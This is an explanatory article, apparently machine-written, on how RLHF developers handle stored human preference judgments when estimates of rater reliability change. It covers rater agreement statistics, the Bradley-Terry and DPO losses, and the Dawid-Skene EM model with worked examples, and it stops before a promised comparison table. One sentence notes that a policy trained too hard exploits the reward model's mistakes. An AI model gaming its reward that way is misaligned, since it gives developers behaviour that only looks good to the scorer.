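# Reweighting, relabeling or freezing stored human judgments when estimates of rater reliability change

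## Stored judgments, reward models and the three choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. Developers use it for questions that no program can settle, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. Both examples come from *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF. The judgments stand in for a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, which is why Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls them the engine of this kind of training.

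Judgments cost money, so developers store them and train on them more than once. They also keep learning about the raters, the people or AI models that evaluated the outputs. A rater may turn out to have been careless for months, or far better than the developer had assumed. By then, models trained on that rater's judgments may already have users. The developer can change how much the old judgments count, collect new ones, or leave things as they are.

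### One comparison, from the screen to the policy

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an incorrect preference from the comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. A user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One response is "That's a tough one." The other sensibly advises the user to split the material into parts, review it regularly, avoid distractions and rest. The rater picked the first response. That choice went into the training data like any other, whether it was a slip or a joke.

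*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an interface in which raters chatted with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and indicated how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic left out the comparisons with the weakest preferences and stored the rest as binary choices of equal weight. Each record is a preference comparison, which consists of a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. Such a record is a stored judgment, meaning one rater's answer about one item before anyone combines it with other raters' answers.

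Some developers collect several comparisons at a time. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) asked raters to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. One inattentive ranking of nine responses therefore produces 36 stored comparisons.

Next, the developer combines the judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step between collecting judgments and training on them. If three raters judged the same pair, the usual method is a majority vote. The result is the derived label, the answer that training will treat as correct. If only one rater saw the pair, the derived label is that rater's answer, even if it was a mistake.

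The developer then trains a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

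Here r(preferred) is the score of the response labeled better, and r(rejected) is the score of the other response to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), turns the difference d between these scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly 1. The logarithm (natural, by convention) of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the preferred response a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

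Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders and averaged the score differences. For the question about studying, the average difference was −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the rater's actual choice and a loss of 5.86. Another user wanted a running routine, and both responses merely asked what kind. The difference was 0.0027, so the probability was almost exactly one half and the loss was 0.69. A third user asked for a singer's home address, and the rater preferred the refusal. The difference was 9.16 and the loss was about 0.0001.

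The size of the correction that a comparison produces during training equals one minus the probability. It is almost zero for the address, one half for the running routine, and 0.997 for the study question. So when the reward model has otherwise learned well, a wrong label produces nearly the largest possible correction whenever training reaches it. Roughly a quarter of the pairs in that dataset had an average difference below zero, which suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

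The last step trains the policy, the model whose behavior the developer wants to change. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the model they started with, because a policy trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This step uses only the score, not the raters' answers. If somebody later corrects the study comparison in the database, neither the reward model nor the policy changes until somebody retrains them.

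Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a shorter route and trains the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, a high score minus a penalty for drift. For any scoring function, the policy that best meets this goal has an exact formula: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by e^(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. Read backward, the formula expresses the score through the policy itself, as β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes the response than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only a difference between two scores for one prompt, so that extra term cancels, leaving:

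loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that developers like the method because it is simpler to run and more stable. But the raters, stored judgments and derived labels are the same as before, and a bad label now affects the policy directly.

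### Why raters disagree so often

A rater who chose between two responses at random would agree with any other rater half the time, so agreement rates should be compared with 50%. Real raters do better, but by less than one might hope. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT raters. OpenAI's screening test doesn't seem to explain the gap, because a separate group of raters who never took the test agreed with each other even more, at 77.3%. The tasks also differed, and Anthropic compared researchers with raters, while OpenAI compared raters with each other.

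Those figures are from 2022, and agreement has not been much higher in later studies using raters with more expertise. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of models on professional work, people judged deliverables from their own occupation. They spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time.

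Part of the reason is that the comparisons are close. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, reasoning that an easy pair teaches a model little. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even the researchers agreed on only about 65% of the hardest pairs, compared with 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed.

Discussion helps less when the question is harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. They estimated the researchers' agreement at 53% before discussion and 68% after it, the latter counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because one person had misread the proposal.

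Raters also disagree because their tastes differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters favored opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one public dataset and 24% in another. Among the disagreements they examined, response length played a part in about four in ten, and a vague prompt in about two in ten.

The wording of the task can also add to disagreement between raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately.

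People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 73.9% where their preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample was small, and these were personal questions about responses written for the participants. Still, if people reverse about a third of their own choices within three days, two strangers are unlikely to agree with each other much more often.

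### A reliability revision and what a developer can do about it

Reliability is the probability that a rater's judgment matches the assumed true answer. It can take the form of a single number or a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the rater gives each possible answer for each true answer. Reliability differs from agreement between raters. Two raters who are each right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on about 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). The definition assumes that a true answer exists. Of the roles that Coyne distinguishes, this is more plausible when raters supply evidence about a fact than when they decide on the public's behalf.

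Developers estimate reliability mostly by comparing raters' answers on the same items, and the estimate can change as more answers arrive. A reliability revision is a change in the estimated reliability of raters whose judgments are already stored.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 comparisons from one rater, whose reliability it assumed was 84%, and then learns that the rater was guessing throughout. One rater could realistically supply that many comparisons. At one point in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, and the collection grew to more than 160,000 comparisons. The guessing could also plausibly go unnoticed, because on ten shared pairs a guesser will match a colleague at least seven times in about one case in six. The revised reliability is 50%, so about 2,500 of the comparisons are correct by chance, but the developer can't identify them from the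 guesser's answers alone.

Reweighting changes how much a stored judgment counts. The developer multiplies the loss for each comparison by a weight before adding the losses up; in Anthropic's data every weight was 1. Random guesses carry no information about which response is better, so the guesser's weight would go to zero and all 5,000 judgments would stop influencing training, including the half that were right by chance. A rater who was less reliable than expected but not guessing would keep some weight. Where several raters judged the same pair, the developer can apply the weights earlier, when it combines their votes.

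To relabel the 5,000 pairs, the developer keeps them in the training set but shows them to other raters and trains on the new answers instead. Since the old answers were random, about half of them, or 2,500, will be reversed, however good the new raters are.

Freezing means leaving the derived label as it is, so the next reward model trains on the same labels as the last one, including the guesses. The developer may still dismiss the rater and attach a warning to the records, but neither changes the training data.

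The number of derived labels a revision can change depends on how many people judged each pair. If the guesser judged alone, all 5,000 labels are guesses. If two other raters also judged every pair and agreed with each other on 73% of them, the guesser's vote made no difference to that 73%. It decided the other 27%, about 1,350 pairs, and removing it leaves those tied. Real data can change by similar amounts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

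A developer can also freeze the raw judgments, which means never overwriting what a rater answered. The guesser's 5,000 answers stay in the store exactly as given, along with a record of who made each judgment, when, under which instructions and with which tools. The developer can still make any of the three choices. Reweighting computes new labels from the original votes, and relabeling adds new votes beside the old ones. Freezing the labels derived from the votes is different from freezing the votes themselves, because it keeps the training data fixed even if everyone now doubts the votes behind it.

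A developer who has kept only the derived labels cannot remove one rater's votes after learning that the rater was guessing. With three raters, a majority vote records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous verdict, and about 42% of the pairs in the data of Lv and colleagues had a split vote. Outside researchers had much the same problem with the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. The public versions contained only combined labels, and one also omitted the pairs with the most disagreement, until Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgments with the help of the datasets' creators.

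## How the Dawid-Skene model estimates reliability and changes old labels

Five anaesthetists used standard forms to rate the health of the same 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once, for a total of 315 ratings (Pullin, *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Rating Data*). Nobody knew any patient's true category, so when the ratings differed, nobody could check which was right.

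Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates anyway. Statisticians had already used similar methods, according to the tutorial *Consensus Modeling*. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted a version of the model to the same ratings. They estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in the first category, 41% in the second, 14% in the third and 7% in the fourth. For 40 of the 45 patients, one category had a probability close to 1. For patient 3, one category had a probability of 40% and another 59%.

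We could count each rater's mistakes if we knew the true answers, but we have to infer those answers from the raters' judgments, and the most probable answers depend on how often each rater makes mistakes. Truth inference estimates the answers and the error rates together, using items that several raters have judged. The Dawid-Skene model is the classic method and the simplest illustration of why a new estimate of reliability changes old labels.

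### The model and its two steps

The model has two kinds of unknown numbers. The first is the frequency of each true answer, written π(k) for answer k. The second is a confusion matrix for each rater, where θ_r(k, j) is the probability that rater r answers j when the true answer is k. If "harmful" and "safe" are the only answers, a confusion matrix has four entries, but all four can be calculated from how often the rater correctly labels harmful responses and how often they correctly label safe ones.

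The model also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true answer is given. If a response is harmful and A misses it, B is no more likely to miss it than before. The probability of several votes on one item is then a simple product. For an item whose true answer is k, it is:

π(k) × θ_A(k, A's answer) × θ_B(k, B's answer) × …

Summing this over all possible true answers gives the probability of the votes on that item. Multiplying these probabilities across items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of all the stored votes for a particular choice of frequencies and confusion matrices. Dawid and Skene looked for the choice that maximizes the likelihood. No general formula gives this choice directly, so they used expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

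The E-step holds the frequencies and confusion matrices fixed and computes T_i(k), the probability that k is the true answer for item i. By Bayes' rule, T_i(k) is the product above for answer k, divided by the sum of the same products over all possible answers.

The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates everything else. If the true answers were known, the best estimate of θ_r(k, j) would be a fraction: among the items rater r judged whose true answer is k, the share on which r answered j. Since they aren't known, each item counts fractionally. An item with a 70% probability of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful item and 0.3 of a safe one. This gives:

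π(k) = average of T_i(k) over all items

θ_r(k, j) = [sum of T_i(k) over items where r answered j] / [sum of T_i(k) over all items r judged]

The M-step uses these fractions because they maximize the expected log-likelihood. For one rater and one true answer, this is a sum of terms c_j log θ_j, where c_j is the fractional count of answer j. Since the θ_j must add up to 1, the sum is largest when θ_j = c_j / (c_1 + c_2 + …). The same argument gives the formula for π. A rater who skipped an item adds nothing to the counts for it.

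A full round of EM never lowers the likelihood. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the numbers barely move.

### One round on a hundred items

Suppose A, B and C each judge the same 100 responses as harmful or safe. The table lists how often each combination of votes occurred. The counts are symmetrical, so harmful and safe responses stay equally common throughout the calculation, and each rater stays equally accurate on both. This keeps the arithmetic short, because one accuracy per rater describes that rater's whole confusion matrix.

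| A | B | C | Items | P(harmful) at the start | After one round | At the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | harmful | 17 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| harmful | harmful | safe | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| harmful | safe | harmful | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| harmful | safe | safe | 9 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| safe | harmful | harmful | 9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| safe | harmful | safe | 12 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
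| safe | safe | harmful | 12 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| safe | safe | safe | 17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The calculation starts with a guess that every rater is right 70% of the time and that half the responses are harmful. In the fourth row, A says "harmful" and the other two raters say "safe". If the response is harmful, A is right and the others are wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0315. If it is safe, the product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0735. The probability of "harmful" is therefore 0.0315 / (0.0315 + 0.0735) = 0.30. Repeating this for the other rows completes the E-step.

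The M-step for A starts with the responses that A called harmful, which fill the first four rows. The expected number of truly harmful responses among them is 17 × 0.927 + 12 × 0.70 + 12 × 0.70 + 9 × 0.30, or about 35.3. The expected number in the whole table is 50, so A's new accuracy is 35.3/50, or about 0.705. The same calculation gives about 0.681 for B and for C.

A's estimated accuracy rises because A agrees with the majority on 82 of the 100 items, while B and C each agree on only 76. The change is small, but later rounds add to it. With the new accuracies, the next E-step raises the value in the fourth row from 0.30 to 0.34. This increases the estimated number of items A answered correctly, which raises A's accuracy again. The fourth-row value reaches 0.49 after ten rounds and passes one half after eleven. The accuracies settle at 0.9 for A and 0.6 for each of the others, where the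 model reproduces the counts in the table exactly.

Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to reach the best fit, and it is slow in this example. Near the end, each round removes less than half a percent of the remaining distance to that fit. A program that stopped after ten rounds would keep the majority's answer on all 18 items where A stood alone, while one that stopped after eleven would reverse all 18. A developer who stores only the winning answers would see 18 reversals between those two rounds, where stored probabilities would show a move from 0.49 to 0.50.

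### Votes weighted by log-odds

With two possible answers and one accuracy p per rater, the E-step reduces to a weighted vote. Divide the product for "harmful" by the product for "safe". Each vote for "harmful" multiplies this ratio by p/(1−p), and each vote for "safe" divides it by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of "harmful" = log[π/(1−π)] + (weights of raters who said "harmful") − (weights of raters who said "safe")

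where each rater's weight is log[p/(1−p)] and π is the prior, the share of responses that are harmful. The answer is "harmful" if the total is above zero. No other rule is right more often, provided the accuracies are correct and the raters err independently. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, describe the general model with full confusion matrices as a weighted voting rule too.

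Majority voting is the special case with equal weights and an even prior. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly assumes all raters are equally reliable.

A labels one response from the fourth row "harmful", and B and C label it "safe". The prior is even, so its term is zero. When all three accuracies are 0.7, every weight is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The total is 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −0.85, which gives a 0.30 probability of "harmful", so the developer stores "safe".

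Later the developer raises its estimate of A's accuracy to 0.9 and lowers its estimates for B and C to 0.6. A's weight rises to 2.20, and B's and C's each fall to 0.41. The total is now 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, so the probability of "harmful" is 0.80. The stored label changes from "safe" to "harmful", although nobody has reviewed the response again or changed a vote.

The prior matters as much as a vote. If only 10% of responses were harmful, the prior's term would be log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, which cancels A's vote. The probability of "harmful" would then be about 0.31 even with the revised accuracies, and the label would stay "safe". For preference comparisons, an even prior is usually reasonable because the developer can randomize which response appears first.

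The weights also distinguish raters who guess from raters who are usually wrong. A guesser's weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, but a rater who is right only 30% of the time has a weight of −0.85, so a "safe" from this rater is evidence for "harmful". Such a rater may have misread the scale or swapped two buttons. A developer using an ordinary reliability score might discard these votes, but reversing them would make them as useful as votes from a rater with an accuracy of 0.7.

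A full confusion matrix can also give one rater's two answers different weights. Suppose a cautious rater flags half of the harmful responses and only 5% of the safe ones. A "harmful" vote from this rater multiplies the odds of "harmful" by 0.50/0.05 = 10, while a "safe" vote multiplies them by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If the rater's accuracy on safe responses later turns out to be worse than the developer thought, labels that depend on the rater's "harmful" votes will change much more than those that depend on "safe" votes.

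### New votes revise old labels

In the example above, the developer announced new accuracies. The Dawid-Skene model estimates them from the votes, and little has to change.

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p_A p_B + (1−p_A)(1−p_B). Double this, subtract 1, and the result factors neatly into (2p_A−1)(2p_B−1). Call it the pair's surplus s, since it is zero when the agreement is no better than chance. With three raters, two surpluses multiplied together and divided by the third leave one rater's accuracy on its own:

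(2p_A − 1)² = s_AB × s_AC / s_BC

Suppose that each pair of raters agreed on 58 of the first 100 shared items. Each surplus is then 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16, so (2p_A−1)² is 0.16 and p_A is 0.7. p_B and p_C are also 0.7. On 21 of these items, A disagreed with both B and C, and the developer stored the answer that B and C gave.

The three raters then judge another 400 items. A still agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, but B and C agree with each other on only 202 of the 400. Over all 500 items, B and C's agreement is now 52%, and their surplus is 0.04. The formula gives (2p_A−1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 0.9. For B and C it is 0.6. These are the revised accuracies from the example, so all 21 old labels flip. They already flip once B and C's overall agreement falls below about 54.3%.

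The agreement between B and C changed, on items unrelated to the 21, while A's agreement rates with each of them stayed the same. If B and C are both fairly good, they should agree with each other fairly often. When they don't, A's agreement with each of them is better explained by A being the good rater.

Chance alone can cause this. With 100 items, an agreement rate varies by about five percentage points in either direction, so the rates for B and C could easily have been unusually high in the first batch.

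So the model routinely revises its estimates for old items. It estimates the frequencies and confusion matrices from the whole collection, and every item's probability depends on them. A new batch of votes can therefore shift every old probability at least slightly, including those of unanimous items, which rise from 0.93 to 0.95 in the table. An item's stored answer changes only if its probability crosses one half.

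A developer can avoid this by fitting the model once and keeping the estimates fixed. Liu and Wang study this arrangement, where new items are labeled using weights from an already fitted model. Old labels stay stable, but later evidence about B and C can't change them. A developer who computes each label when the votes come in and never recomputes it also prevents later evidence from changing old labels, perhaps without realizing it.

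### How much overlap the estimates need

The Dawid-Skene model works only if the votes contain enough information to determine its unknowns. Statisticians call a model identifiable when no two different sets of parameters produce the same distribution of votes.

With yes-or-no items and full confusion matrices, each rater has two unknown error rates. The true frequency of "harmful" is also unknown, so two raters leave five unknowns. Their votes can combine in four ways, but the shares of those combinations must add up to 1, so only three are free. Three shares can't determine five unknowns, however many items the raters judge. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and eight combinations, so seven shares are free, which is just enough.

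Two raters' votes aren't enough to estimate each rater's accuracy, even if we assume that the two labels are equally likely and that each rater is equally accurate on both. The votes provide only one useful number, the agreement rate, and there are two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 58% is consistent with both raters being right 70% of the time, or with one being right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In the second case, it doesn't show which rater is better. To tell whom to believe, a developer with two votes per item needs a third rater, some items with known answers, or an additional assumption.

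If only one rater judged each item, as often happens with preference comparisons, the developer can't learn anything about reliability from the votes alone. Every revision then has to draw on information from outside the stored judgments. Items with known answers help most directly, because the developer can compare a rater's answers with the known ones. *Consensus Modeling* recommends including such items for this reason.

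The estimate can fail even when there are as many quantities as unknowns. If B is guessing, B's surplus with A and with C is zero, and the formula for A's accuracy becomes zero divided by zero. This effectively leaves only A and C, and two raters are too few. A rater who is close to guessing causes a similar problem, because the formula then divides by a very small number.

In the hundred-item table, changing a single answer from B can make A's weight infinite. Suppose B had given the opposite answer on one of the 18 items where A disagreed with both B and C. A and B would then agree on 59 items, and B and C on 51. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.16 / 0.02 = 1.44, so 2p_A − 1 would be 1.2, and A would have to be right 110% of the time. Since that is impossible, the best fit puts A's accuracy at exactly 100%, which makes A's weight infinite. Other raters could not outvote A, however many there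 were, unless at least one of them was also estimated to be 100% accurate. Estimates from a hundred shared items are therefore a poor reason to change a hundred labels, at least when two of the three raters are as weak as B and C.

Not every rater has to judge every item. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) proved that under certain conditions a developer can recover the confusion matrices from pairs of raters alone. Pairs need less data than triples because two raters have more items in common than three do, and there are fewer combinations of answers to estimate. The main condition is that for each possible answer, some rater rarely gives that answer by mistake.

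One well-trained rater who judges some of the same items as every other rater can satisfy this condition for all the others, even if the developer doesn't know who that rater is. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues therefore suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters has some in common. This is easy to arrange before collection starts, but doing it afterward requires buying new judgments.

Large collections often have little overlap between raters by default. ImageNet, an image collection used to train many vision models, had roughly two to five judgments per image from a pool of 25,000 workers, according to Liu and Wang. Two workers picked at random from such a pool may have judged few or none of the same images.

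### Where the fit can go wrong

Raters with few judgments cause a similar problem to B's single click. If a new rater has judged four items and agreed with the final answer each time, the M-step estimates their accuracy as 4/4, and their fifth vote overrules everyone else's. The 1979 data had the same problem. A full confusion matrix on a four-point scale has 12 free numbers, so five anaesthetists and the category frequencies make 63 unknowns for 315 ratings. Only about three patients belonged in the fourth category, so for an anaesthetist who read the forms once, the model had to estimate a whole row of the matrix from about three ratings. Pullin and colleagues note that the original analysis produced error rates of exactly 0 and 1.

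The usual remedy is a prior distribution on each confusion matrix, which acts like a set of imaginary judgments. If the developer gives each new rater ten of them, seven right and three wrong, a rater who was right on all four real judgments has an estimated accuracy of 11/14, or 0.79, and a weight of 1.30. This estimate is sensible, but it rests mostly on the developer's assumption. As real judgments accumulate and outweigh that assumption, the labels that depend on this rater will change.

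EM's probabilities are also too certain, because EM finds a single best set of accuracies and then treats them as exact. In the example, 0.80 is correct only if A's accuracy is 0.9, which a hundred items can't establish. The software that Pullin documents can instead draw many plausible sets of frequencies and confusion matrices and average an item's probability over them. This average is a better guide than EM's single figure for deciding whether to overwrite a stored label.

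The model also can't determine from the votes alone which answer is which. If A, B and C have accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and every true answer is reversed, the likelihood is the same. With K possible answers there are K! equally good solutions (two for yes-or-no items, 24 for a four-point scale), because reordering the true answers and the confusion matrices in the same way leaves the likelihood unchanged. For preference comparisons, the wrong solution would reverse every stored preference.

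*Consensus Modeling* uses simulated data from five reviewers, 100 items and three possible answers to demonstrate the problem. The simulated reviewers were mostly accurate, but the first fit was run without that assumption. Several runs of the same program on the same data then settled on different solutions. A standard check compares the variation between runs with the variation within them, and should give a value close to 1. For many entries in the reviewers' confusion matrices, the value was above 5, and the highest was 8.2.

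The fix is to assume that raters are right more often than wrong, through either the prior or the starting point. EM reached the sensible solution in the worked example because it started at 0.7; starting at 0.3 would have led to the reversed one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) shows how to restrict this kind of model to one of its two solutions. The assumption is safe for most collections, but it fails where most raters make the same mistake, for instance on a trick question, and the model will then assign high probability to the wrong answer.

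The starting point also matters because EM never lowers the likelihood from one step to the next, so it can stop at a solution that is better than everything nearby but worse than one farther away. If every accuracy in the example starts at 0.5, the E-step gives every item a probability of one half, the M-step returns 0.5 for every rater, and the estimates never change. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues point out that the quality of EM's solution is hard to characterize in general, though other methods can supply a good starting point. An easier precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Otherwise, a label may flip between two versions of a dataset because EM started from different values, even though nothing about the raters has changed.

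Violations of the assumption that raters make mistakes independently are the hardest to fix. Suppose B and C give identical answers because both always prefer the longer response, or because they are AI judges built on the same underlying model. Their surplus is then 1. If each still agrees with A 58% of the time, the formula gives (2p_B−1)² = 0.16 × 1 / 0.16 = 1, so B and C are estimated to be always right and A to be right only 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet A may be the only one reading the responses. More votes from the same three raters would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

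Difficult items violate the assumption less severely, because all raters are more likely to be wrong on them at the same time. A single confusion matrix per rater can't represent this, and Han and colleagues, among others, have added a difficulty for each item.

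## Later truth-inference models and how much they improve

The Dawid-Skene model estimates each rater's reliability only from that rater's own votes, and many raters cast very few. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) compared methods on 19 datasets of repeated judgments. In one dataset, 461 raters supplied 1,720 labels, an average of fewer than four each.

Suppose a new rater, D, has judged five harmful responses and five safe ones, and the other raters' votes leave little doubt about which were which. D labeled all five harmful responses correctly and flagged one safe response by mistake. As with the newcomer in the last section, the Dawid-Skene model estimates from this record alone that D never misses a harmful response, so a "safe" vote from D overrules almost any number of other raters. Later models each change one of the assumptions behind this result, and some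 handle D much more sensibly than others.

### Item difficulty

GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives every item its own difficulty. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, write its central formula as:

P(rater r is right about item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d_i × q_r))

Here q_r is the rater's skill, and d_i is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A rater with zero skill is guessing, and every rater is close to guessing on an item with d_i near zero. A vote's weight, log[p/(1−p)], equals d_i × q_r, so a rater's vote counts for more on an easy item than on a hard one.

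A model with a single accuracy per rater estimates D's accuracy as 9/10 regardless of which item D got wrong, but GLAD's estimate depends on the item. Suppose nine of D's items are easy (d = 2) and one is hard (d = 0.5). If D got the hard item wrong, the best-fitting skill is 1.94, which means 87% accuracy on an item with d = 1. If D got an easy item wrong, the best-fitting skill is 1.09, or 75%. If D made no mistakes, the best-fitting skill would be infinite, so modeling difficulty doesn't by itself prevent the model from overrating a newcomer.

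Modeling difficulty also has a limited effect on labels. Every vote on an item has the same factor d_i in its weight. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, this factor changes the size of the weighted total but not its sign. A hard item therefore gets a probability closer to one half but keeps the same answer, unless modeling difficulty also changes the raters' estimated skills.

### Priors and pooling

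A prior of the kind described in the last section deals with D's record more directly. Chao Liu and Yi-Min Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, worked with ratings of search results, where even a second rating per result was too expensive. To check the raters, the company mixed a small set of shared items into their regular work. Their model, HybridConfusion, adds imaginary judgments m(k, j) to each rater's real ones:

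θ_r(k, j) = [times r answered j when the truth was k, plus m(k, j)] / [items r judged whose truth was k, plus the sum of m(k, ·)]

For each true answer, the default settings add four imaginary correct judgments and one imaginary judgment for each possible wrong answer. D's estimated accuracy is then (5 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.90 on harmful responses and (4 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.80 on safe ones. A "safe" vote from D multiplies the odds of "safe" by 0.80/0.10 = 8, whereas the Dawid-Skene model would multiply them by infinity.

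Bayesian classifier combination (BCC), by Kim and Ghahramani, uses the same kind of prior and averages over all plausible confusion matrices instead of picking one. Venanzi and colleagues extended it to a community model (CBCC), which sorts raters into groups with similar confusion matrices:

P(rater r belongs to group g) ∝ (share of raters in g) × P(r's votes, if r belongs to g)

Suppose half the raters are careful and right 90% of the time, and the rest are careless and right 60% of the time. D got nine out of ten answers right, which is 9.6 times as likely for a careful rater as for a careless one. D therefore has a 91% probability of being careful and an expected accuracy of 87%. This estimate is steadier than one based on D's ten judgments alone, but it also depends on other people's work. If the careful group turns out to be less accurate than the developer thought, D's votes lose weight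 even if D has made no new mistakes.

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler model, in which a rater's weight is (a + judgments)/(b + mistakes), where a and b are imaginary judgments and mistakes added to the rater's record. With a = 15 and b = 4.5, D's weight is 25/5.5, or about 4.5. A rater with 100 mistakes in 1,000 judgments has the same accuracy as D but a weight of 9.7. Weights never fall below 1 under the recommended settings, so the model can't treat the judgments of a rater who is usually wrong as evidence for the opposite answer.

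### A better starting point for EM

EM's result depends on its starting point, which *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) computes from the votes, using a table of how often three raters, or three groups of raters, give each combination of answers:

P(A says i, B says j, C says l) = Σ_k π(k) × θ_A(k, i) × θ_B(k, j) × θ_C(k, l)

Each true answer k contributes one product to the sum. Under certain conditions, only one set of products adds up to a given table, apart from the order of the answers. Tensor decomposition, which splits the table into these products, can therefore recover the confusion matrices. EM then refines the result. With enough votes, this combination is provably close to the best that any method could do.

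On a four-point scale, the table for three raters has 64 cells, and D's ten judgments can fill at most ten of them. Ibrahim and Fu (2021) point out in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that such tables are hard to estimate reliably when votes are scarce. Better starting values also leave the likelihood unchanged, so without a prior, EM can still estimate that D never misses a harmful response.

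Ibrahim and Fu work with pairs of raters, and they also show how to fill in pairs who never judged the same item. For yes-or-no items with one accuracy per rater, the idea reduces to a short formula. Suppose D and E have no items in common, but D overlaps with F, E overlaps with G, and F and G overlap with each other. In terms of the surpluses from the last section (twice the agreement rate, minus 1):

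s_DE = s_DF × s_EG / s_FG

This is useful for large collections where most raters have never seen the same items. But with ten shared items, chance moves a surplus by about 0.3 in either direction, while two raters who are each right 70% of the time have a true surplus of only 0.16.

### How much accuracy the later models add

Zheng and colleagues ran 17 methods on five datasets and found that none was consistently best. The first four columns below give the percentage of correct labels on their four datasets with fixed answer choices. The last column gives the mean over Li and colleagues' 19 datasets, which partly overlap with these four.

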